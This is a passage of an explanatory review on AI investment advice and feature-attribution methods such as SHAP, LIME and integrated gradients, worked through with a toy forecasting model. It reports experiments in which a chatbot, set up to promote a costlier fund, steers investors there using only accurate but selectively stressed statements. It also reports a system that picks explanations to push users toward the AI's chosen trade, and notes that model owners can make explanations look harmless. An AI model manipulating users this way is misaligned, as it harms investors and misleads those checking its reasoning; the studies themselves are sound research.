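| Financial professional | 82.2 | 38.4 | 60.3 |

With the neutral label, the chatbot raised correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. But on average, no adviser made investors meaningfully better at telling the funds apart than they were alone, when they chose correctly 63.7 percent of the time.

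Knowing what they were doing did little to protect investors from a chatbot's bad advice. Among those who invested 67 or more, 88 percent picked the right provider without help, but fewer than half did after a chatbot argued for the wrong one.

Fees, the only difference between the funds, came up in about 91 percent of the AI conversations. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly in 99 percent of 1,000 trials. But a chatbot promoting provider A could lead an investor to the worse fund using only accurate statements, by stressing the low commission and barely mentioning the 9 percent fee.

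Disclosing a conflict of interest didn't change how often investors followed the chatbot. Investors in the bank version knew that another participant, representing the bank, might earn a bonus depending on their choice, but they weren't told which fund earned it. A disclosure such as "The bank earns more if you choose B" would have given them a reason to look at A again, but nobody tested that. The result is stronger evidence against vague statements about possible conflicts, which are common, than against disclosure in general.

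The experiment can't show how much of the chatbot's influence came from its explanations, because no group saw a recommendation without reasons. In an exploratory analysis, Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was. Those ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage over human advisers, so the quality of the argument may have mattered.

### When reasons crowd out the reader's own judgment

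Overreliance means following an AI recommendation when it is wrong. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured it directly. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The classifier was 98 percent accurate, which left too few errors to study overreliance, so the researchers altered its inputs until half of its recommendations were wrong.

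On average, participants used the AI to correct 0.6 of their own mistakes and abandoned 1.0 correct answers. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues found that some of these ratings were associated with abandoning more correct answers and others with abandoning fewer.

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent overrelied on it more, abandoning more of their correct answers (a total coefficient of 0.173). They tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes went with abandoning more correct answers, and they contributed 0.211 and 0.217 to the total. The remaining −0.255 comes from comparing people who judged the AI equally competent and equally responsible. Among them, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer correct answers,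 perhaps because seeing the AI's reasons helped them notice bad ones.

The mechanism is plausible, since people sometimes stop checking a colleague's work because the colleague explains it well. The evidence that SHAP scores caused harm is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the scores, but not how transparent people found the AI, and the scores raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192). Multiplying along the chain gives 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03, which is close to zero. The direct correlation between seeing the scores and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people. People who followed the AI may also have called it competent afterwards because they had followed it.

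Pricing a car, like valuing a company, involves weighing several features under uncertainty. But most people know something about cars, and each car in the task had a correct price.

Investors often have information that the model lacks. The retiree knows the cash has to be available in six weeks, and a portfolio manager may know that a company's finance director has just resigned. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how people use such knowledge when an AI shows its reasoning. Each of 752 participants predicted 40 hiring outcomes from invented résumés and earned 7.5 cents for each correct prediction. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which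 had the largest influence on the outcome, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

Participants always answered once before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterward. One group saw only the recommendation, and the other two also saw its reasoning, one in a brief version and one in a long version. In the last 20 rounds, final answers agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time without reasoning, 81.3 percent with the brief version and 81.7 percent with the long one. Chen and colleagues describe this as an increase in trust, but they measured whether participants adopted the AI's recommendations.

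The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. The researchers conclude that the displayed reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge, which is probably part of the explanation. But the reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first half of the experiment, when following the AI was usually a good idea. Because the improvement is measured from the first half to the second, that higher starting point would shrink it even if nobody ignored the new information. The rise in agreement after people learned what the AI was missing is more convincing evidence of crowding out.

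The task is further from investing than from car prices, but its structure fits a saver's position better. A fluent explanation of why a stock should rise may make it easier to forget the retiree's six weeks.

### From uptake to money

Higher uptake produced better results in the one experiment that took place in a bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 130 customers recruited at two branches of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. The customers decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans. The loans were real and had already been repaid or had defaulted, so the researchers could calculate what each decision would have earned, and they paid some customers accordingly.

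After a first round of decisions, customers received advice from an AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from what they believed was a banker alone. They were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. The effect was concentrated in loans with higher risk ratings. Not telling customers about the AI's involvement made no significant difference, which suggests that they weren't impressed by the combination of human and machine. A follow-up experiment online, with identical advice in both groups, suggested that the effect came from emotional trust in the adviser.

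Payoffs were about 45 percent higher with the banker involved. That estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding near-total losses, so it doesn't mean that the average customer took home 45 percent more. Every customer also saw the same ten loans, and the result could have been different with another ten.

Yang and colleagues varied whether advice came from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker together, but did not vary the explanations. A banker's involvement gave no information about whether a particular borrower would repay. It helped because people followed the advice more, and both the AI's advice and the joint advice were right on seven of the ten loans. The researchers warn that this greater reliance could make customers worse off if the AI were unreliable.

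*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) reports a stock-trading simulation from Japan that varied the AI's reliability. In it, 242 people traded one company's shares for 60 virtual days. All but one group had help from a model that predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the price chart mattered to each prediction, and sentences from a language model giving reasons to expect each of the three outcomes. Some participants saw only the explanations for the outcome the model rated most likely. Others saw all of them, including those that supported a different outcome. One group saw the prediction without explanations, and another had no AI support.

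When the model was right 75 percent of the time, seeing only the supporting explanations increased its influence, and people who saw only those did better than people who saw everything. When it was right 33 percent of the time, no better than guessing among three outcomes, the opposing arguments reduced its influence, and people who saw everything did best. Even with the poor model, people who saw only supporting explanations did better than people who saw the prediction alone. The groups contained only 31 to 41 people each and everyone traded the same stock, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

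Fukuchi and Yamada then built a system that predicts how a user will react to each combination of explanations and shows the combination most likely to lead them to the trade the AI selects. In a further test, it brought people's decisions closer to the AI's when the model was accurate. The researchers intend the system to help users, but it would work equally well for a broker who wanted to steer clients toward the trades with the highest commissions.

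### Why the results differ

The small effect in the Korean experiment is compatible with the large one in the index-fund experiment because the two made different comparisons. In Korea, everyone received advice and only the rationale varied. The index-fund experiment compared having a whole conversation with receiving no advice.

The AI's accuracy explains much of the remaining difference between the results. The AI was right on half of the cars and 70 percent of the German loans, and the lemonade adviser was nearly perfect apart from one disastrous failure. An explanation that only makes people follow the AI's advice more often will therefore look harmful for the cars and beneficial for the loans and the lemonade.

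The format of an explanation doesn't seem to matter much. In the hiring experiment, brief and long reasoning had almost the same effect. In the index-fund experiment, investors could send the chatbot up to ten messages but most often sent only one, so its persuasiveness didn't depend on a long conversation.

Whether the reader can check anything in the explanation probably matters more. Suppose the momentum figure behind the example model's purchase at R = 1 and M = 1 came from the wrong company. The true value of M is 0, and the model should not have bought. The explanation "Revisions and momentum were both strong" sounds as convincing as it would if the data were right, but "The share price has risen 12 percent in six months" would alert anyone who follows the company and knows that it hasn't.

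Few of the explanations in these experiments gave people a way to check the advice. The lemonade labels didn't, and no label could have warned players about the failure, because the forecast that day was for sunshine and making ten cups was a sensible decision. The Korean rationale described the portfolio only in general terms. The opposing arguments in the trading simulation came closer, because they gave people a reason to doubt the prediction. Investors in the index-fund experiment could fully check the fees, but they had to do the arithmetic, and the chatbot was set up to do something other than help them with it.

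### What a decisive test would measure

A better experiment would give investors a mix of good recommendations and bad ones whose faults the researchers had planted. A bad recommendation might rest on a wrong input, ignore what the investor had said about needing cash, or favour a fund that charges more for the same holdings. The researchers would then know which advice was sound without having to wait for market results. They would report g and b separately, because a rise in both can go unnoticed in a single figure for agreement or accuracy.

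All groups should see the same recommendations. One group would get no explanation, and others would get feature scores, a counterfactual or a written rationale. Another group should get a placebo, an explanation that sounds right but has no connection to the decision. The lemonade experiment shows why the placebo is necessary. If the placebo works as well as the real explanation, people are responding to the presence of reasons rather than their content.

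The sample would have to be large. In the index-fund experiment, investors followed the neutral chatbot about 65 percent of the time when it promoted the worse fund. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 65 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group if each person made one decision. If they measured actual returns instead, and explanations added half a percentage point a year, they would need about 14,000 people in each group for a year. That assumes individual returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 points. Scoring decisions by their expected value would require far fewer people and lose little information.

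The test should also last long enough for people to see some advice fail, since the effect of the lemonade labels changed within days. It should include professionals too. The German bank's staff used the AI's risk ratings when they prepared advice, and 27 of them produced recommendations about as accurate as the AI's own, but they saw no explanations. None of these experiments involved an allocator judging a manager's account of a trade. Researchers could test that fairly easily by altering some accounts so that they no longer match the stored inputs, mixing them with unaltered ones, and counting how many of the altered accounts pension fund analysts catch.

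## How do feature-importance methods produce their scores?

The SHAP scores in the car-pricing experiment are an example of feature attribution, which is common in research on financial models. Černevičienė and Kabašinskas (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*, reviewed 138 papers from 2005 to 2022. Most of the papers used feature importance, SHAP or rule-based methods, and stock-price prediction was one of the three most popular tasks.

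Different methods can give different scores for the same forecast without anyone making a mistake, because they measure slightly different things. The example model, f = R + R×M, is small enough to show this by hand. It forecasts 2 percent for the stock with R = 1 and M = 1. The baseline is an average stock, with R = 0 and M = 0, whose forecast is 0, so the methods have 2 percentage points to divide between revisions (R) and momentum (M). This is difficult because the product R×M depends on both.

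### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a forecasting model, the features are the players and the forecast is what they produce together.

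The first step is to find the forecast when only some features are known and the others stay at the baseline:

- with neither feature, 0
- with R alone, 1 + 1×0 = 1
- with M alone, 0 + 0×1 = 0
- with both, 1 + 1×1 = 2

The second step is to reveal the features in every possible order and record what each one adds. If R comes first, it adds 1 and M then adds 1. If M comes first, it adds nothing and R then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives R a Shapley value of (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5 and M a value of (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

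For a model with d features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S of other features, of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the forecast when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

This rule is popular because it is the only one with four properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) list in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The shares add up to the total. Two interchangeable features get equal shares. A feature that never changes the forecast gets a share of zero. If a model is the sum of two parts, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the parts.

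In the example, only one set of scores satisfies these properties. The formula is the sum of R and R×M. The first part doesn't depend on momentum (M), so R gets its full 1 point. In the second part, neither feature contributes anything without the other, so each gets half a point. The totals are therefore 1.5 for R and 0.5 for M. Splitting the product evenly is a convention about fairness, though, and isn't derived from the market.

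An input's score can differ from the amount the forecast would fall if that input were set back to average. Resetting revisions would lower the forecast by 2 points, although their score is 1.5, and resetting momentum would lower it by 1 point, although its score is 0.5. Revisions alone could not have triggered the purchase either. Their score equals the buying threshold of 1.5, but the forecast with revisions alone is only 1.

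The scores also divide credit for the forecast, not for the decision to buy. An analyst could instead apply the same procedure to the decision, counting a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0. R or M alone gives 0 and both together give 1, so each feature gets half the credit, whereas revisions got three-quarters of the credit for the forecast.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is a stock with the same revisions but average momentum (R = 1, M = 0), the difference to explain is 1 point, and the method attributes all of it to momentum. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that each answer is valid for its own baseline. A portfolio manager who wonders why the model bought this stock and not a similar one probably wants the baseline with the same revisions.

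### How SHAP fills in missing features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values for model predictions. Other researchers had already applied Shapley values to predictions, but Lundberg and Lee showed that several existing methods, including LIME, had the same general form.

Most trained models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to fill in a value. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average forecast given the known features, S. This average is hard to estimate, so they offer two simplifications. One treats the features as independent and draws the missing values from a set of background data. The other also treats the model as linear and replaces each missing feature with its average.

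Suppose an analyst uses 100 other stocks as the background. To find the value of R alone, the software keeps R = 1, inserts the momentum of each background stock in turn, and averages the 100 forecasts. If momentum averages zero across those stocks, the result is 1, as before. The scores add up to the difference between this stock's forecast and the average forecast for the background stocks. A "missing" feature is therefore one with a typical value, and the analyst decides what is typical by choosing the background stocks.

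The other problem is computing time. A model with 20 features has about a million possible sets of known features, and one with 200 has about 10⁶⁰. Three shortcuts are common:

- Sampling. The software tries a random selection of orders. Four times as many orders halve the typical error.
- Kernel SHAP. This method recovers the Shapley values from a weighted regression. In the example, it looks for two scores that sum to 2 while staying as close as possible to what each feature achieves alone, which is 1 for R and 0 for M. The best compromise is 1.5 and 0.5, which misses each target by half a point.
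- TreeSHAP. For models made of decision trees, like the one Rasekhschaffe used, this algorithm exploits the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. It offers two ways of filling in missing features, which give different scores when features are correlated.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for neural networks that moves gradually from the baseline to the actual input instead of switching features on one at a time. Along the way, it measures the forecast's slope with respect to each feature, meaning how fast the forecast changes as that feature changes. A feature's score is its total change multiplied by its average slope:

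scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

In the example, R and M rise together from 0 to 1, so both equal α at every point. The slope with respect to R is 1 + M = 1 + α, which averages 1.5 along the path. The slope with respect to M is R = α, which averages 0.5. These scores match the Shapley values and sum to 2.

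Averaging the slopes along the path avoids a weakness of using only the slope at the end. Rasekhschaffe's procedure caps scores at 3. If a stock's score would be 4 without the cap, a small change in any feature leaves it at 3, so every slope is zero and no feature seems to matter. The path to that stock passes through lower scores, where the slopes are not zero.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley method sometimes give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs start at a baseline of 0, and the first rises to 1 while the second rises to 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the entire path. The Shapley method splits the credit evenly because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for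 either result "somewhat subjective".

The method needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so it suits neural networks. A decision tree's forecast changes in steps and is flat between them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which describes how a model behaves close to one input. LIME creates many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a limited number of features, to the weighted results and reports its coefficients. The weight is typically exp(−distance² ÷ width²), so the chosen width determines how local the explanation is.

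In the example, let a and b be small changes to R and M. The forecast becomes

(1 + a) × (2 + b) = 2 + 2a + b + ab

In a very small neighbourhood, ab is negligible, so the local slopes are 2 for revisions and 1 for momentum. Raising R by 0.1 adds 0.2 points to the forecast, while raising M by 0.1 adds 0.1. The slopes are rates of change, not shares of the forecast, so they need not sum to 2.

The standard LIME software for tabular data first divides each feature into ranges, four by default. A coefficient then describes the effect of being in the same range as the stock in question. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains this procedure and shows that some choices of the width used to weight samples can reduce a coefficient to zero. Suppose that R and M are both spread evenly around zero and the width is so large that all samples count equally. Momentum's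 coefficient is then zero, like its average effect across all stocks. Two analysts could therefore both report using LIME, even though one gives momentum a score of 1 and the other a score of 0.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and five other methods all approximate a complicated model with a linear one. The methods differ in which inputs they use to fit the linear model and how they measure its error. The table shows how well the two sets of scores reproduce the example model's forecasts.

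| Input | Model's forecast | Using Shapley values | Using local slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, M = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R = 1, M = 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| R = 0, M = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R = 0, M = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The Shapley values match the forecasts for the stock and the baseline but are wrong in between. The local slopes match three of the four forecasts but give the average stock a forecast of −1. Han and colleagues proved that no linear explanation of a nonlinear model can be accurate in every neighbourhood, so it makes sense to choose the method by the question. Someone who wants to know how a slightly smaller revision would affect the forecast needs slopes, while someone comparing the stock with an average one needs Shapley values.

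### Scores for a whole model

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst shuffles one feature among the stocks, so that each stock gets another's value, and checks how much worse the forecasts become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express this as a ratio:

reliance = average error with the feature shuffled ÷ average error without shuffling

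A ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and 1 means that it makes no difference.

Suppose that actual returns equal the example model's forecast plus luck, that the luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that R and M are unrelated. The average squared error is then 100. Replacing M with another stock's value M′ changes the forecast by R × (M′ − M), which adds 2 to the average squared error. Replacing R changes the forecast by (R′ − R) × (1 + M), which adds 4. Dividing the new errors by the original gives ratios of 1.04 for revisions and 1.02 for momentum. Both are close to 1 because monthly returns are mostly luck, so in investing a useful feature can have a small ratio. Momentum's ratio is above 1 even though its average effect on the forecast is zero.

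Permutation importance uses actual returns, while the other methods do not. If the formula had no predictive power, both permutation ratios would be 1, but the Shapley values for the stock would still be 1.5 and 0.5. A chart of SHAP values therefore looks as convincing for a model that cannot predict returns as for one that can.

Analysts also summarise a model by averaging SHAP values over many stocks. They usually average the absolute values so that positive and negative scores don't cancel out. In the example, the signed averages are zero for both features. If both features are normally distributed, the average absolute values are about 0.80 for R and 0.32 for M.

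### What investment researchers and firms do with the scores

*Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demirbaga and Xu, 2024) applied LIME and SHAP to models that forecast each stock's excess return for the next month. It compared four types of model, using data on 209 company characteristics from 1957 to 2022. The most accurate was XGBoost, a program that builds a sequence of decision trees. Its three most important features were a stock's maximum return, its price relative to its 52-week high, and its momentum over 12 months. Each had an average absolute SHAP value slightly above 0.03, while about 200 other features contributed about 0.06 in total.

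A single decision tree relied on similar features, but a neural network and a method that compares each stock with its nearest neighbours relied more on company characteristics such as revenue growth and age. Demirbaga and Xu concluded that past performance is the key determinant of differences in stock returns, partly because the models that emphasised it were more accurate. The scores are not enough to support this conclusion. Fisher and colleagues point out that a feature can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another, so a ranking mainly describes the model that produced it.

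The accuracy figures are also hard to believe. XGBoost's forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in returns in data it was not trained on, but monthly stock returns are far less predictable than that. Forecasts that good should make money almost every month, yet the best Sharpe ratio in the study was 1.67. A likely cause is that some feature leaked information from the month being forecast. Maximum return would be a good feature to check first. It normally records a stock's highest daily return in the previous month, so if the dates were off by one month, it would contain part of the return being forecast.

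Asset managers use the same tools. Vontobel's *The signals beneath the surface* describes how the Swiss firm explains a stock-picking model that is also built from decision trees and uses more than 200 features. Because SHAP values can be added together, the firm can combine them into a few groups, such as growth, profit and valuation. For the drug company Roche, growth features had the largest effect on the forecast at the end of October 2025. Their contribution had changed sharply around the end of July, shortly after Roche reported better growth on July 24. Across health-care companies worldwide, profit mattered more in the first half of the year and growth mattered more later.

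In the Roche example, the scores connect a change in a forecast to an event an investor can look up. This doesn't establish that the higher growth score was justified, and Vontobel doesn't report how well the forecasts did. The article is also marketing material, and its disclaimer states that the models it describes do not refer to any strategy the firm offers.

Researchers have extended these methods to systems that choose portfolio weights directly. *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2024) trains a neural network by trial and error in a simulated market, then uses SHAP, LIME and feature importance to examine its choices, so that investors can check whether the system follows their investment policy while it is trading.

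A more recent application predicts company decisions rather than share returns. Ao, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Forecasting and Temporal Feature Evolution of Stock Repurchases in Listed Companies*, trained neural networks on data from 2014 to 2024 to predict which Chinese companies would buy back their own shares. They examined the networks with SHAP and with attention weights, which indicate how much a network draws on each earlier period. A long spell of low valuation was an early signal of a buyback, and a sharp improvement in cash flow was a late one. Ao and colleagues describe the first as the motive for buybacks and the second as the trigger. They may well be right, but the scores only show which data helped the networks predict buybacks, not what the managers were thinking.

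### What the scores are good for

The best evidence for attribution methods comes from using them to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about atheism or Christianity. It correctly classified 94 percent of posts it had not seen. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On a new collection of websites, the program's accuracy fell to 57 percent. A version trained without many of these misleading words reached 69 percent, although it had done worse on the original test.

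An investment model can fail in the same way if its good performance on historical data depends on a quirk that won't recur. In another part of the study, people with no training in machine learning looked at the explanations and marked words for the program to ignore. Each round took less than four minutes on average, and after three rounds the program was considerably more accurate on the new websites.

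Bad features are easiest to spot in a list of important features when they are obviously irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical model that used patients' identification numbers, which anyone would question after seeing them in such a list. A maximum return with the wrong date would attract less attention because its name sounds reasonable. In that case, the size of the score is often the useful clue, because it is suspicious for a single feature to account for most of a stock forecast.

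Attribution can also help people judge whether a model uses sensible inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. This is good evidence that explanations can expose a specific fault to people who know what to look for. It doesn't show that they improve judgment in general, because the test had no comparison group and no good model that the students could have wrongly rejected.

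A fund that already uses a model can compute scores regularly to detect changes in which features the model relies on. Suppose momentum's average absolute SHAP value doubles within a year. Either someone has retrained the model or the data has changed, and the firm can find out which by running last year's model on this year's data. If the increase remains, the data caused it. A risk officer could then check whether the fund's holdings have become one large bet on momentum, well before the returns show any problem.

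Scores that add up are also easier to audit than a written description, because anyone with the stored inputs, the model and the baseline can recompute them and check the total. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions because researchers often leave out the assumptions behind them. An allocator who receives a SHAP chart needs to know at least which stocks served as the background, how the software filled in missing features, and whether the scores describe the forecast, the portfolio weight or the decision to buy.

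## When do feature-importance scores mislead an investor?

So far, the example model's two features have been unrelated, but real inputs are usually related. For instance, analysts tend to raise their profit forecasts for companies whose shares have been rising. Such correlation changes importance scores even when the formula and the stock stay the same, which is one of several reasons an investor can draw the wrong conclusion from a correctly calculated score.

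### Correlated features

Suppose revisions (R) and momentum (M) are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The real correlation is probably weaker, but a strong one makes the effect easy to see. The formula f = R + R×M still forecasts 2 percent for the stock with R = 1 and M = 1, but the average forecast across all stocks rises from 0 to 0.8 because the average of R×M equals the correlation. The SHAP scores therefore total 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

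The split of the 1.2 between the features depends on what the software substitutes for a missing feature. The independent version draws the missing value from all stocks. The conditional version draws it only from stocks that share the known value. Under these assumptions, the expected value of either feature is 0.8 times the value of the other, so if R = 1, momentum averages 0.8 instead of 0. The table compares both versions with the simpler method of setting missing features to zero.

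| | Zero baseline | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with neither feature known | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With only R known | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 |
| With only M known | 0 | 0 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| With both known | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score for R** | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| **Score for M** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each score is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In the independent version, R adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it comes first and 2 − 0 = 2 when it comes second, which averages 1.1. M adds 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and 2 − 1 = 1, which averages 0.1. In the conditional version, R adds 1 and 0.4, which averages 0.7, and M adds 0.8 and 0.2, which averages 0.5. The zero-baseline scores are the Shapley values from the previous section.

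Momentum's share of the total is therefore 25 percent with the zero baseline, 8 percent in the independent version and 42 percent in the conditional one. None of these figures is wrong, but an investor who saw only the 8 percent would probably conclude that momentum hardly mattered. In fact, the model would not have bought the stock if its momentum had been average.

The conditional version can also give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose another model uses only revisions, so that f = R, and it forecasts 1 percent for the same stock. If only M is known, the expected forecast is 0.8 percent, because stocks with high momentum usually have high revisions too. M adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.4, and R gets the other 0.6. Momentum therefore gets 40 percent of the credit.

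Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and offered the independent average as an easier approximation. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warned that this approximation could produce very wrong explanations, even of a linear model, and they extended Kernel SHAP to allow for dependence between features. Their method was more accurate in simulations, but they measured accuracy against the conditional definition, so the result doesn't show whether that definition is the right one.

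Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, however the same quantities are related in the outside world. To measure one input's effect, an analyst should therefore set it to a value and leave the others distributed as they normally are. In their example, a model copies one of two features that always match, and the conditional definition gives half the credit to the feature the model ignores.

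Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same thing in real data. Their linear model, trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the popular argument that Shapley values are the only scores with certain desirable properties. The theorem picks out a single set of scores only after someone has decided what the forecast is when features are missing, which can be done in many ways.

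Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the two camps are answering different questions. They trained a model on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, then reset each applicant's features to the average in order of their scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the independent scores, because the conditional scores led them to reset features with little influence on the model. In another test, they simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the conditional scores identified more of the 40. The model tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, and the conditional scores shared the credit with the rest of the group.

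An investor who wants to know what a model does with momentum therefore needs the independent version. The conditional version is more useful to an allocator who already has a lot of money in momentum funds and is considering the manager whose model is f = R. That model doesn't use momentum, but the score of 0.4 indicates that its forecasts will often rise and fall with momentum. A correlation between the forecasts and momentum would also show this.

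Researchers have not settled on one version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. A manager could get most of the benefit of that split by reporting both versions. In the example model, switching from independent to conditional moves 0.4 points from revisions to momentum, which shows how much of the explanation depends on the correlation between them.

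### Inputs that could not occur

The independent version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on stocks that don't exist. With a correlation of 0.8, only about 1 in 740 stocks with R = 1 has momentum below −1. If the software draws momentum from all stocks, about 1 in 6 of the artificial stocks it creates has momentum that low.

A model trained on real stocks has seen almost no stocks like these, so its forecasts for them are close to arbitrary. Suppose a retrained version of the example model forecasts a loss of 10 percent for any stock with R above 0.5 and M below −1, but its other forecasts are unchanged. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 real stocks are in that range, so the two versions give the same forecast for almost every real stock. But the average forecast with only R known falls from 1 to about −0.5. For the stock with R = 1 and M = 1, the revisions score falls from 1.1 to about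 0.35, and the momentum score rises from 0.1 to about 0.86. An investor who compared the two charts would think the fund had switched from a revisions strategy to a momentum strategy.

*shapr* (2025), which describes free software for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's output for implausible combinations of feature values "holds little practical relevance". Permutation importance has the same weakness, because shuffling one feature breaks its relationship with the others.

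The conditional version avoids impossible stocks, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that it needs a further model of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to estimate with 200 features. Looking up real stocks with the same value would avoid the need for that model, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails badly. If no other stock has a revision score of exactly 1, knowing R is enough to identify the stock, and so is knowing M. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so each ends up with 0.6 on average. The credit would be split equally under any formula, so an investor would learn nothing about the model from the scores. Software can average over similar stocks instead, but then the scores depend on what it counts as similar.

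An analyst can limit the damage by choosing background stocks that resemble the one in question, since a mixture of two similar companies is at least plausible. The analyst can also check how many of the artificial stocks are unlike any in the historical data, and distrust the scores if many are. Even a careful check depends on the model owner's honesty. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have shown an owner can make explanations look harmless while hardly changing the model's predictions.

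### Rankings that change when the forecasts do not

Investors often see importance scores as a ranked list, and the ranking is usually the least reliable part. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit-risk data. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important features but not on their order. The rank correlation among the eight was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A borrower or investor who saw only one of the lists would have no reason to suspect the disagreement. Averaging the two wouldn't help much, because they measure different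 things.

Storing a feature differently can also change the scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact values, such as a person's age, with ranges. The model's predictions barely changed, but the SHAP scores moved by more than their sampling error. LIME's score for age also changed, but its standard measure of how well it fits the model stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, so it did not reveal this. The paper recommends reporting a noise floor, which is the spread of results when an analyst reruns the explanation several times on the same model and input. Readers can then ignore any difference smaller than that.

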